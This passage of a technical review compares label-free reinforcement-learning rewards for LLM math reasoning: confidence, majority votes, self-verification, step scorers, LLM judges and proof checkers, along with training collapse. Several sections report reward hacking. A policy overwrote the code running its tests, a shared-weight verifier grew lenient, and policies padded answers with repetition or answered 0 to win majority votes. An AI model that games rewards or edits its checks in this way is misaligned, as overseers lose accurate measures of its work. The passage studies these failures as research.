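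Sharing weights can also break the assumption that the majority never changes. If it held, long training would bring accuracy to that of the base model's majority vote. The TTRL experiments showed that training can raise accuracy well above that level. He et al. report 68.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after such training, against 50.8% for a vote over 1,024 samples from the base model, so the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems.

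Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that an intrinsic reward adds no new information about which answers are correct, but that training on it can still draw out what a model already knows. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response can require an impractical search. Training towards high-scoring responses makes the model's knowledge easier to reach, so it can do more than make a policy surer of its existing answers. How well this works depends on how much probability the base model already gives to good responses.

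### The gap between generating and checking

The same reasoning applies when a model checks its own solutions. Its checking can improve its answers only if it is good enough at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a measurement. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, the generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f),$$

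where $J$ is average accuracy and $f_g$ is the generator after the verifier has filtered or reweighted its solutions. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and the verifier approves 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions it approves 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so accuracy among approved solutions is 75% and the gap is 35 points. A verifier that approves half of each kind leaves accuracy at 40%, and the gap is zero.

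Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On factual questions it was below one percentage point at every size of Qwen-2, although the largest model answered 41% of them correctly. A model that does not know a fact has little basis for checking it. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking should be much easier than solving, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's 9% accuracy by 17 points but did not help the smaller models, which apparently lacked the careful reasoning needed to check a grid. The results show that a particular model can struggle with a check that is easy in principle, though the models date from 2024 or earlier and current ones of the same size may do better.

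The gap also shrinks as models train on solutions they have approved themselves. When Qwen-1.5 models did this repeatedly on GSM8K, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k fell for large k, which suggests that the models were rejecting rare but correct solutions. These results support the claim that self-generated rewards eventually stop improving a model, and suggest that it applies to a model's explicit verdicts as well as its confidence.

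### Running the code and checking the proof

A program can exploit the same asymmetry without relying on a model's judgment. He et al. describe several systems that do this, none of which needs a human answer key for each problem. LADDER, an earlier project from the group behind the self-judging experiments on integration, checks a proposed antiderivative by evaluating it numerically at sampled points. Absolute Zero has a model write its own programming tasks and gets the reference answers by running the code. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into a formal language, in which the proof checker Lean can verify every step of a proof in seconds.

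The main advantage of checks outside the model is that they do not weaken as the policy improves. An LLM judge may miss a subtler mistake in a better-written proof, but Lean applies the same rules to every proof. A checker can also reward a correct solution that the policy's own majority vote would have rejected. JURY-RL combines the two approaches by sending the most common answer to a proof checker.

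Formal checks cover only work that people or software can express in code or formal logic. Some researchers try to extend them by changing the task. He et al. also count ordinary text as an external source of rewards, because a program can hide the next words and reward the model for predicting them. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) transforms open-ended tasks such as summarising a report. A program sets a hidden value in the transformed task and computes the reward from that value and the outcome, without a judge. The reward is exact for the transformed task, but good performance on it still has to carry over to the original task.

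Many practical checks are also incomplete. A program that crashes is certainly faulty, but one that runs may still give wrong results. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that many available checks can reliably reject visible failures but cannot certify success. Tests written by people often have this limitation because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive.

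### How accurate a check must be

An imperfect check can still be useful. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a noisy verifier and finds that the outcome depends on a single number,

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate},$$

the share of correct solutions it accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts. (This $J$ is unrelated to the accuracy in the previous formula.) If $J$ is positive, correct solutions gain probability and errors mostly slow the process down. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing on average, and if it is negative, wrong solutions take over.

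We can use this condition to compare very different rewards. A majority vote has $J = 1$ when the majority is right, because it accepts every correct rollout and no wrong ones, but its $J$ is negative when the majority is wrong, because it then accepts some wrong rollouts and no correct ones. The integration judge that Simonds and colleagues used accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, so its $J$ was roughly 0.8. Unlike a vote, it could accept a correct answer that most rollouts missed.

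Experiments with random verifier errors support the view that moderate noise is tolerable. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the verifier accepted 5% of bad programs and rejected 5% of good ones. It fell only to 0.869 when both rates were 30%. These figures come from one random seed, and differences between neighbouring settings were irregular, so only the broad pattern is informative.

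Errors that the policy can learn to exploit are more dangerous than random ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies verifiers that accept particular wrong answers, and varies how many problems share the same wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate fixed. Sharing could suppress reward hacking or amplify it, so the overall error rate is not enough to predict the result. A program that checks answers is also exploitable if the policy can change it, and so is not independent of the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the code that ran its tests, and hacking appeared in two of eight cases with reinforcement learning alone.

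### Self-verification on Countdown

He et al. compared an external reward with an intrinsic one on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 20, one solution is $3 \times 5 + 7 - 2$. Checking a solution takes only a few operations, even though finding one requires search.

The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. In the self-verification runs, the model proposed an expression and then judged it using a written checklist. It had to confirm that the expression was valid, used each number exactly once and equalled the target. The comparison runs used either average log-probability or the verdict of an exact checking program as the reward.

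Self-verification reached much higher accuracy than the log-probability reward with both models. Its verdicts became less accurate around update 200, as the policy began producing wrong expressions that the check accepted, and then recovered. From then on, they agreed with the exact program more than half of the time, though even random verdicts would agree half of the time. The policy's true accuracy rose throughout. In a similar experiment, Simonds and colleagues found that their most explicit prompt worked as well as a rule-based checker; each gave a gain of about 20%.

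The method depended on the model's ability to follow the checking instructions. The 1.7B base model failed to learn with a shorter prompt adapted from Simonds and colleagues. Its instruction-tuned version learned with both prompts, improving from above 60% to above 80%.

He and colleagues treat this experiment as evidence for external rewards, but the reward came from the same model that wrote the solutions. The reward is therefore intrinsic by their own definition, and it lacks the independence they praise in compilers and proof checkers. Huang and colleagues instead count a model's judgments of its own responses as a form of self-reward, alongside confidence, and treat training on either as sharpening.

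Self-verification differs from confidence because it involves a new calculation. The result of evaluating $3 \times 5 + 7 - 2$ can contradict the answer the model preferred when it wrote the solution, so the theorem about majority voting does not apply. But the calculation uses only arithmetic the model has already learned. The experiment therefore shows that checking can make better use of a model's knowledge than measuring its confidence, but it does not show that the policy received outside information.

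Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft-SVeRL* that if the policy and the verifier share weights, training can raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. With a fixed verifier, the policy can raise its reward only by writing responses that the verifier scores highly. In their run with no safeguard against growing leniency, accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 updates. Using a frozen copy of the model as the verifier prevents this leniency, though the policy can still find solutions that fool it.

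### Where step scorers and separate judges belong

The division into intrinsic and external rewards combines two separate questions: whether the reward adds information the policy lacks, and whether training the policy changes the check. The table applies both questions to the signals discussed so far.

| Signal | Information from outside the policy | Does the check change as the policy trains? |
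|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, majority vote | None | Yes, when the current policy supplies it |
| Self-verification with shared weights | None, but checking adds a calculation | Yes |
| Self-verification by a frozen copy | None beyond the base model | No |
| PRM | Its training labels, or another model's knowledge | No, unless developers retrain it |
| Separate LLM judge | The judge's knowledge and any labels used to train it | No, unless developers retrain it |
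| Running code, proof checker | The result of the computation | No |

PRMs and separate judges are external to the policy, so they can correct mistakes that it makes consistently. A PRM trained on human marks passes on some of what the markers knew. But neither stays reliable the way a proof checker does. Song and colleagues paired generators and verifiers of different sizes and found that, for a fixed verifier, the generation-verification gap shrank as the generator became more capable, because its errors were harder to detect. A fixed scorer is therefore likely to become less useful as the policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

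Developers can update the scorer in response, but they need new information to do so. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes obtaining true answers for a selected part of the training set, since labelling all of it would be expensive. The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, which He and colleagues cite as an external reward, was likewise independent because it learned from mathematicians' scores.

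## The signals compared in the same training runs

Most of the results so far come from experiments on one kind of reward, each with its own models, problems and settings. Scores from different experiments are hard to compare because the starting model, the prompt and the length of training all affect accuracy. It is fairer to train copies of one model on the same problems with the same algorithm and change only the reward. Three studies from 2026 do this, or come close, and each includes a run with the true answers.

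### Confidence and a step scorer

*PRISM*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services and Arizona State University, compares self-certainty with GenPRM-7B, the PRM that writes an analysis before it scores. The team first tested how well each score separated right solutions from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-3B answered every MATH-500 problem once and got somewhat more than half of them right. The reported effect size is equivalent to the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5. GenPRM reached 0.89 and self-certainty reached 0.44, so wrong solutions tended to have slightly higher self-certainty than correct ones.

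This test pools solutions to 500 different problems, and a model's self-certainty may be higher on some kinds of problem whether or not it solves them. GRPO only compares solutions to the same problem, so these differences cancel out. A score that fails the pooled test can therefore still be useful in training, at least for a while.

To turn GenPRM's verdicts into a reward, the team used it to score every paragraph of each finished solution, as well as the solution's completeness, meaning whether it gave any answer, right or wrong. The reward is the harmonic mean of the lowest paragraph score $m$ and the completeness score $c$, $2mc/(m+c)$. A complete solution ($c = 1$) with one doubtful paragraph ($m = 0.2$) gets 0.33.

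PRISM's weighted sum of this reward's advantage and the one from self-certainty is

$$A_i = \gamma\,A_i^{\text{self-certainty}} + A_i^{\text{PRM}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ matters a good deal, because computing each advantage separately gives both signals the same spread, however informative they are. Suppose four rollouts have PRM rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and self-certainties of 20, 19, 21 and 20. The PRM advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the self-certainty advantages are 0, −1.41, +1.41 and 0. With $\gamma = 1$ the totals are +1, −0.41, +0.41 and −1, so the policy moves away from a solution the PRM scored 0.9 and towards one it scored 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.25$ the totals are +1, +0.65, −0.65 and −1, which preserves the PRM's ranking. The team reduced $\gamma$ from 1 to 0 over the run for the 3B model and kept it at 1 for the 7B model.

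The 3B model trained on MATH for 300 updates, about six passes through the data, and the 7B model trained on the harder problems of DAPO-17k. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Minerva Math is a set of university-level problems.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 |
| with true answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 |
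| with self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| with the PRM | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| with both (PRISM) | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| with true answers | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |
| with self-certainty | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| with the PRM | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| with both (PRISM) | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |

Part of the 3B model's near-total collapse under self-certainty is probably a failure to stop writing rather than a loss of arithmetic. In one published sample, the trained model correctly finds a remainder of 23 but doesn't put the answer in a box, as its instructions require. It goes straight on to set itself an unrelated problem about eigenvectors. A program looking for one boxed answer would mark that solution wrong.

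When trained on the PRM alone, the policy also gradually stopped boxing its answers, so its measured accuracy on the training problems dropped while the PRM's reward kept rising. The reward did not discourage this because GenPRM checked that an answer was present but not that it was boxed. The 3B model still beat its starting scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, so its mathematics had evidently improved. Its score of 0.4% on Minerva Math may just mean that the evaluation software could not find its answers.

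The combination seems to work because rewarding self-certainty trains the policy to use the answer format, while the PRM limits overconfidence. During the first 58 updates, a policy trained on self-certainty boxed its answers more often than one trained on the PRM. But withholding the reward when the box is missing would also keep the answers boxed. The team decided against such a rule because formatting rules differ from task to task and have to be written by hand. Without a run that combines the PRM with a formatting rule, it is hard to know whether self-certainty improved anything besides formatting.

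The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. The team evaluated the model at the end of training, long after the confidence run had peaked. Zhao and colleagues trained the same 3B model for only one pass through the same data, and their self-certainty run came within about three points of PRISM's final scores on GSM8K and MATH-500. Using the final checkpoint is still reasonable, because self-certainty had almost no correlation with true accuracy during training, and a developer without labels could not tell from the reward when to stop. They could, however, decide in advance to stop after one pass.

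*PRISM* reports an average improvement of 34% over self-certainty, which is a difference in percentage points averaged over both models and all three tests. The difference is 54 points for the 3B model, because of the collapse, and 14 points for the 7B model. Nearly all of the 7B difference comes from GSM8K. On the other two tests, PRISM leads by 3.4 and 1.1 points.

The GSM8K scores of the 7B models are odd. The run with true answers reached only 67.9%, while a run with true answers in the next study took the same base model to 90.8%. The second run used easier training problems, but that seems unlikely to explain a 23-point gap on grade-school arithmetic. Trouble with the answer format is again a plausible cause. PRISM's 16-point lead over true answers on this test is therefore weak evidence that it is the better reward.

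Other details of the design are reasons to treat the results with caution. GenPRM-7B was trained on labelled solutions and is more than twice the size of the 3B policy, so the policy may have benefited from its knowledge of mathematics. The 7B runs lasted only 73 updates according to the listed settings, which may be why self-certainty did not collapse on two of the tests. In those runs, the policy could write up to 3,072 tokens with true answers or self-certainty but only 1,024 with the PRM. Each model answered each test question once, always choosing the most likely token. The standard error on MATH-500 is about two points, so the test does not show a clear difference between PRISM and true answers for either model.

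### Votes checked by a proof

Chen and colleagues tested more rewards on more models. Their own method, JURY-RL, takes a majority vote among eight rollouts, but rewards the majority answer only if software can prove it. A 32-billion-parameter language model translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean, in up to eight attempts. A second model checks whether a translation matches the original question. A third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean then checks. If a proof succeeds, the rollouts with that answer receive 1 and the rest receive 0.

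A failed proof does not mean that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the search for a proof may have failed instead. Giving every rollout zero would teach the policy nothing from that problem. JURY-RL instead turns to the rollouts that disagreed with the majority. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the group. For each dissenting rollout, let $z_i$ be the share of the other dissenters that gave the same answer, and let $\bar z$ be the average of $z_i$ over the dissenters. The rewards are

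$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority}\\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the dissenters}\end{cases}$$

with $c = 0.01$. They always add up to zero. Suppose four rollouts give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third.

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| Second | 3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 |
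| Third | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

Chen and colleagues describe this fallback as a penalty on the unproved majority, but here it barely affects the majority. The policy instead moves towards its second most common answer and away from the rarest. But when the majority has five votes and the three dissenting answers all differ, the majority is penalized heavily. Its reward differs from theirs by only 0.00625, but GRPO magnifies the difference, giving the majority an advantage of −0.77 and each dissenting answer +1.29, exactly as if all three dissenting answers were right.

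The fallback can hardly be a reliable way to find correct answers. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, about four-fifths of the groups with a wrong majority contained no correct rollout, so in those groups the fallback could only promote another wrong answer. It probably helps mainly by keeping the policy's answers varied. The number of different answers per problem fell sharply during training with $c = 0$ but stayed high with any positive value. The fallback also matters less as training proceeds, because the pipeline proved the majority answer for 53% of groups at the start and 71% at the last checkpoint the team examined.

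The comparison runs made six passes over the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct served as the LLM judge, explaining its reasoning and then answering true or false. The same model also served as a teacher by solving each problem, and the policy earned a reward for matching its answer. CoReward is a variant of voting that rewords each question and uses the vote on one version to label the other. The table shows the average accuracy on five mathematics tests: GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC and two years of AIME.

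| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Self-certainty (answer only) | 33.0 | 27.4 | 44.0 |
| Entropy (answer only) | 37.3 | 26.0 | 44.2 |
| Majority vote | 34.9 | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| CoReward | 37.9 | 30.9 | 44.0 |
| LLM judge | 37.3 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Teacher's answers | 39.1 | 33.2 | 45.6 |
| JURY-RL | 39.1 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
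| True answers | 38.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |

The ranking of the label-free signals depends on the model. Llama ended up slightly worse than before training with either confidence reward, while voting and the judge brought it within a point of its score when trained on true answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, confidence, voting and the judge all finished within about a point of each other. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that results varied by model. Of the model and subject combinations it tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics stayed stable with voting, and it collapsed with self-certainty after about 200 updates.

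Chen and colleagues computed the "self-certainty" in this table from the log-probabilities of the final answer's tokens, which makes it a different measure from the one Zhao and colleagues used. They computed entropy over the same tokens. The run is therefore closer to a test of CRew, which Du and colleagues had tried only on finished solutions. As a training reward, confidence in the answer did no better than the alternatives, and it came last on the smallest model.

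The judge's result is more surprising, because the judge was at least ten times larger than any of the policies. On all three models, the policy gained just under two points more when the 72B model solved the problems than when it judged the solutions. This goes against the idea that judging is easier than solving, at least for school mathematics and a judge given only a short prompt. In one printed example, the problem asks for the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$, and the Lean pipeline proved the proposed answer, 1152, correct. The judge wrongly set $x = y$, found a different maximum and did not recognise 1152 as correct.

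JURY-RL's reward approved fewer wrong answers than the judge's, but also fewer correct ones. Of the answers that its Lean pipeline approved on the training problems, 84.5% were correct, against 75.9% for the judge. The pipeline approved 88.0% of the correct answers, and the judge approved 96.1%. Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so the pipeline's false approvals come from translation errors, where the statement it proves differs from the original question. The external check therefore depends partly on a language model's translation of the problem, which is less reliable on hard problems. The translator produced a valid Lean statement for 95% of MATH-500 problems but only 67% of those from AIME 2025.

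Chen and colleagues conclude that JURY-RL matches training on true answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, they base this on an average over nine tests, including code and general knowledge, on which both methods score 43.9%. In mathematics alone, training on true answers scores 1.5 points higher on that model and slightly lower on the two smaller ones. JURY-RL looks better on pass@k, with $k$ between 4 and 16 depending on the test, where it beat training on true answers by 1.6 to 4.1 points on all three models. The judge did worst on this measure with Qwen2.5-7B, where pass@k fell from 56.8% before training to 54.0%, even though ordinary accuracy rose.

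Another of their experiments casts doubt on how precise any of these rankings are. To test the fallback, the team replaced it with a majority-vote reward, so that the majority answer received 1 whether its proof succeeded or failed. By the published formulas, this is the same reward as plain majority voting, so the two runs should have scored about the same. But Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% across the nine tests with plain voting and 34.2% with the variant, which solved no AIME problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 32.6% with plain voting and 28.3% with the variant.

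Chen and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that rewarding an unproved majority answer speeds up collapse, but plain voting rewards that answer just as much. Either the code differed from the formulas, or two runs with the same reward can finish seven points apart, perhaps because one collapsed and the other did not. If runs can vary that much, most of the gaps in the table are too small to rank the rewards. The poor results for confidence with Llama and the general gain from training the Qwen models are more trustworthy because the differences are larger.

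Some of the benefit of JURY-RL and the teacher may come from bringing in outside models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this by changing where the votes came from. The researchers sampled solutions, kept those whose answer matched a target and fine-tuned the policy on them, without reinforcement learning. The target was either the policy's own majority answer or the consensus of other models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the policy's own answer raised accuracy on the mathematics test closest to the training problems by 1.5 points, and the consensus raised it by 4.5. For a 7B policy, the two targets gave similar gains on MATH-500, 9.0 points with its own answer and 8.5 with the consensus.

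### A judge that gives a probability

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested whether a better judge could replace the answer key. It has the cleanest controls of the three studies, though Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the judge. The judge is a Qwen model with about 27 billion parameters and an added component, trained to choose between listed options. It reads a problem and a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. These scores are calibrated if they match how often the solutions are correct, so that about 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 are correct.

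Two adjustments follow. The judge sees the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the program averages the two probabilities to remove position bias. It then corrects the average $p$ with the formula

$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad a = 1.036,\; b = -0.556,$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. If the judge gives 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, the average is 0.8 and the reward is 0.71. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled solutions by other models and kept them fixed during training. The reward never uses the answers to the training problems, but it does depend on some labels.

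The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which could already solve 72% of MATH-500. It trained for 100 updates on the harder MATH problems, with 32 problems per update and eight rollouts per problem, so it saw fewer than 60% of the training set. Training used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a difference in reward matters as well as the ranking. One control run gave random rewards, since Qwen models sometimes improve even then. Another used a plain judge with the same Qwen model and prompt, but took its probabilities from the ordinary next-token distribution.

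| Reward | MATH-500 after 50 updates | MATH-500 after 100 updates | Pass@4 after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.2 | 72.2 | 85.2 |
| Random | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.8 |
| Plain judge | 74.8 | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Calibrated judge | 73.9 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 76.9 | 89.2 |

The calibrated judge beat the random reward by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.05 to 6.05, so the gain came from the judge's scoring of the solutions. Training with the judge scored 0.1 points below training with true answers, with an interval for the difference of −1.75 to +1.5. This rules out a large disadvantage for the judge, but only for this model and length of training.

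The study does not show that calibration makes a better policy. Training with the calibrated judge gave a final score 1.3 points higher than training with the plain one, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.1, but the score was lower halfway through. Evaluating the same halfway checkpoint a second time gave 74.85% instead of 73.9%, so chance alone could reverse the order. The two judges were also more similar than their names suggest. Both averaged over option orders, and each had its own correction fitted on the same labels. The calibrated judge differed in having extra training in choosing between options.

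That training did make the reward more accurate. During the runs, the average gap between the stated probability and the true share of correct solutions was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the plain one. In groups with a single correct rollout, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59% of the time and the plain judge 52%. But in 57% of groups the rollouts were all right or all wrong, so a better ranking could help only in the other 43%.

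Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy for 50 updates on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. In this run the judge also scored the steps by estimating where the first error was, and wrong solutions earned partial credit for the share of steps before it. The policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500 with this reward, which used no answer key, and 75.3% when trained with true answers. The interval for the difference is −2.9 to +0.5 points.

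A small disadvantage is plausible because the judge overestimated the share of correct solutions on these problems, putting it at 28% when it was only 17%. Correct solutions received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. That gap is about a third as wide as the answer key's, and this version of GRPO does not rescale the rewards to widen it. The judge's partial credit was more useful as a supplement to the true answers. When the true answers determined which solutions were correct and the judge graded only the wrong ones, the policy reached 75.7%, the best result on the hard problems, though not by a reliable margin.

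The judge located errors better than chance. The researchers took 800 failed solutions and had the original policy finish them from just before the step the judge flagged, then from just after it. Including the flagged step lowered the success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%, while including a randomly chosen step made no difference.

### What each reward costs

The substitutes differ more in the compute they need than in accuracy. The table lists the extra model calls each study's procedure would need for one update of 1,024 rollouts (eight for each of 128 problems).

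| Reward | Extra calls per update | What each call does |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, majority vote | 0 | – |
| Teacher's answers | 128, on the first pass only | A 72B model solves the problem |
| PRM in PRISM | 1,024 | A 7B model writes an analysis of the solution |
| LLM judge in JURY-RL's comparison | 1,024 | A 72B model explains and gives a verdict |
| Calibrated judge | 2,048 | A 27B model reads the solution and writes nothing |
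| Proof check in JURY-RL | Up to 4,096 | A 32B model translates, checks or attempts a proof |

The number of model calls is only a rough guide to computing time, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it. Judging 256 solutions took the calibrated judge 146 seconds of a 340-second update, running on its own graphics processor. Proofs are also much longer than verdicts. On MATH-500, the prover's responses averaged 5,858 tokens, while a 72B judge's averaged 464.

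Chen and colleagues found that an update with true answers took about 100 seconds. Proof checking added about 200 seconds when none of the answers had come up before, and the judge added about 80. However, the judge scored only the majority answer to each problem, and scoring all eight rollouts would take longer. Proof checking also takes less time as training proceeds, because the system stops at the first successful proof and stores the result to reuse if the same answer appears again.

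On these figures, the teacher seems to give the best results for the work it requires. It needs only one solution per problem, which the developer can reuse on every later pass, and it did better than the judge in mathematics on all three models. But it requires a model that can already solve most of the training problems, and the answers must be short enough to compare.

### The comparisons side by side

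Few studies test confidence, a PRM and an LLM judge on the same policy, and none of these three studies does. *PRISM* does not test a separate judge, and Chen and colleagues do not test a PRM. Agnihotri and Kapoor test neither confidence nor a dedicated PRM, though their judge can score steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) compares its method with true answers, voting, self-certainty and CoReward, but not with a PRM or an LLM judge. Wilson and colleagues consider it unsettled when label-free training works at all.

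In each of the three studies, the best substitute for ground-truth labels relied on a model that was larger than the policy or had learned from labelled solutions. The results therefore partly measure how much a policy can learn from a more capable scorer. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge this about their judge, which is about 15 times the size of the policy. Confidence and voting used no such model, but still came close in short runs on Qwen models.

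| Study | Signals compared | Length of training | Best without true answers | Its score and the score with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRISM*, 3B | Self-certainty, PRM, both | 300 updates | Both combined | 63.6 and 67.2 on MATH-500 |
| *PRISM*, 7B | Self-certainty, PRM, both | 73 updates | Both combined | 73.2 and 72.0 on MATH-500 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Confidence, votes, judge, teacher, proofs | Six passes through MATH | Teacher and proofs, level | 39.1 and 38.7 on five tests |
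| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | The same | Six passes | Teacher | 33.2 and 32.0 on five tests |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | The same | Six passes | Votes checked by proofs | 46.9 and 48.4 on five tests |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, Qwen3-1.7B | Random reward, two judges | 100 updates | Calibrated judge, by an uncertain margin | 76.8 and 76.9 on MATH-500 |

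## What happens when confidence is rewarded for long

Most of the encouraging results for confidence rewards came from short runs, or from runs where researchers kept the best version of the model and discarded later ones. For example, Zhao and colleagues' main runs lasted 58 updates. When training continues longer, accuracy usually rises, levels off and then falls while the reward keeps climbing.

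In the most systematic study of this, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, with 64 problems per update and eight rollouts per problem, and measured accuracy on AMC and two years of AIME. At first, training with the majority-vote reward gave accuracy at least as high as training with true answers on all three tests. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

They then tried to prevent the collapse by changing the training settings, which greatly affected when it happened. With 32 rollouts per problem, the policy collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight, it lasted a full pass through the data, about 265 updates. A vote among more rollouts is more reliable, but it also pushes the policy more consistently towards the majority answer. Scoring a batch of 64 problems once and then updating the policy on one problem at a time led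 to collapse within 20 updates, because most of the rewards were out of date by the time the policy learned from them. A penalty for drifting from the starting model delayed the decline by only about 40 updates. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the policy still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

He and colleagues also compared five rewards, each with its own tuned settings: majority vote, self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and sequence probability. They conclude that all five rise and then fall, and that tuning changes only the timing. The evidence is strongest for voting. The five-way comparison lasted one pass, and neither voting nor self-certainty had collapsed by the end. Self-certainty stayed stable at every number of rollouts they tried, but improved the policy very little. It can collapse, as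 it did in *PRISM*'s 300-update run, but their experiments do not establish that it must.

### Why accuracy rises before it falls

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, give a small example in which training on self-certainty first helps and then hurts. A policy can give three kinds of response to a problem. Most of its responses are hesitant and wrong, some are correct and more confident, and a very few are wrong and more confident still. If their confidence scores are $d = 0$, 1 and 2, training changes the probability of each kind $b$ to

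$$p_\theta(b) = \frac{p_0(b)\,e^{d_b\theta}}{\sum_{b'} p_0(b')\,e^{d_{b'}\theta}},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability and $\theta$ grows as training continues.

| Amount of training, θ | Hesitant and wrong | Correct | Very confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.19 | 24.2% | 51.5% | 24.2% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 25.3% | 72.7% |

Rewarding confidence at first makes correct responses more likely, because the model is more confident in them than in its typical response. Correct responses later become less likely, because the probability of rare, very confident mistakes grows faster. With enough training, accuracy goes to zero while average self-certainty keeps rising.

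Lu and colleagues built the example to have this property, so it shows only that the pattern is possible. It still helps answer the argument that confidence is a good reward because it correlates with correctness. Researchers measure that correlation on typical responses, but long training moves the policy towards the most confident responses it can produce, which may be quite different from typical ones.

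### How each reward fails

These rewards fail in ways that follow from their formulas. Sequence probability falls with every extra token, so rewarding it favors short answers. In a run by He and colleagues, the policy became more confident while its answers became too short.

Token entropy and average log-probability fail in the opposite way. Both are averages over the solution, so easily predicted text raises the reward, and the easiest text to predict is a repetition of what the policy has just written. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.30. Adding 200 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.155 without adding any mathematics. Policies trained on either reward did start to repeat themselves. He et al. suggest fixing sequence probability by adjusting it for length, but using the average log-probability to do this would replace its current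 failure with repetition.

Voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. The vote depends only on the final answer, so making the solution shorter or longer doesn't directly raise the reward. When all eight rollouts agree, they also all receive the maximum reward of 1, so GRPO makes no change.

The slow decline of self-certainty is harder to explain. Comparing each distribution with a uniform one is less aggressive than maximising probability directly, according to He and colleagues. But self-certainty is an average over tokens, so predictable padding should raise it too. Lu and colleagues found signs of this late in training. On a problem about the divisors of 284, the policy repeatedly checked its list but left out 142, although it had already worked out that 284/2 = 142. Its wrong solution had an average self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for a correct solution from an earlier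 version of the policy.

Majority voting can also be exploited, by giving the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* documents this in Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. After 846 updates, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for a question about a spinning wheel, but again answered 0. Both rollouts received the full reward because all the others had answered 0 too. The model could evidently still do the science on at least these questions, but it no longer gave the result as its final answer.

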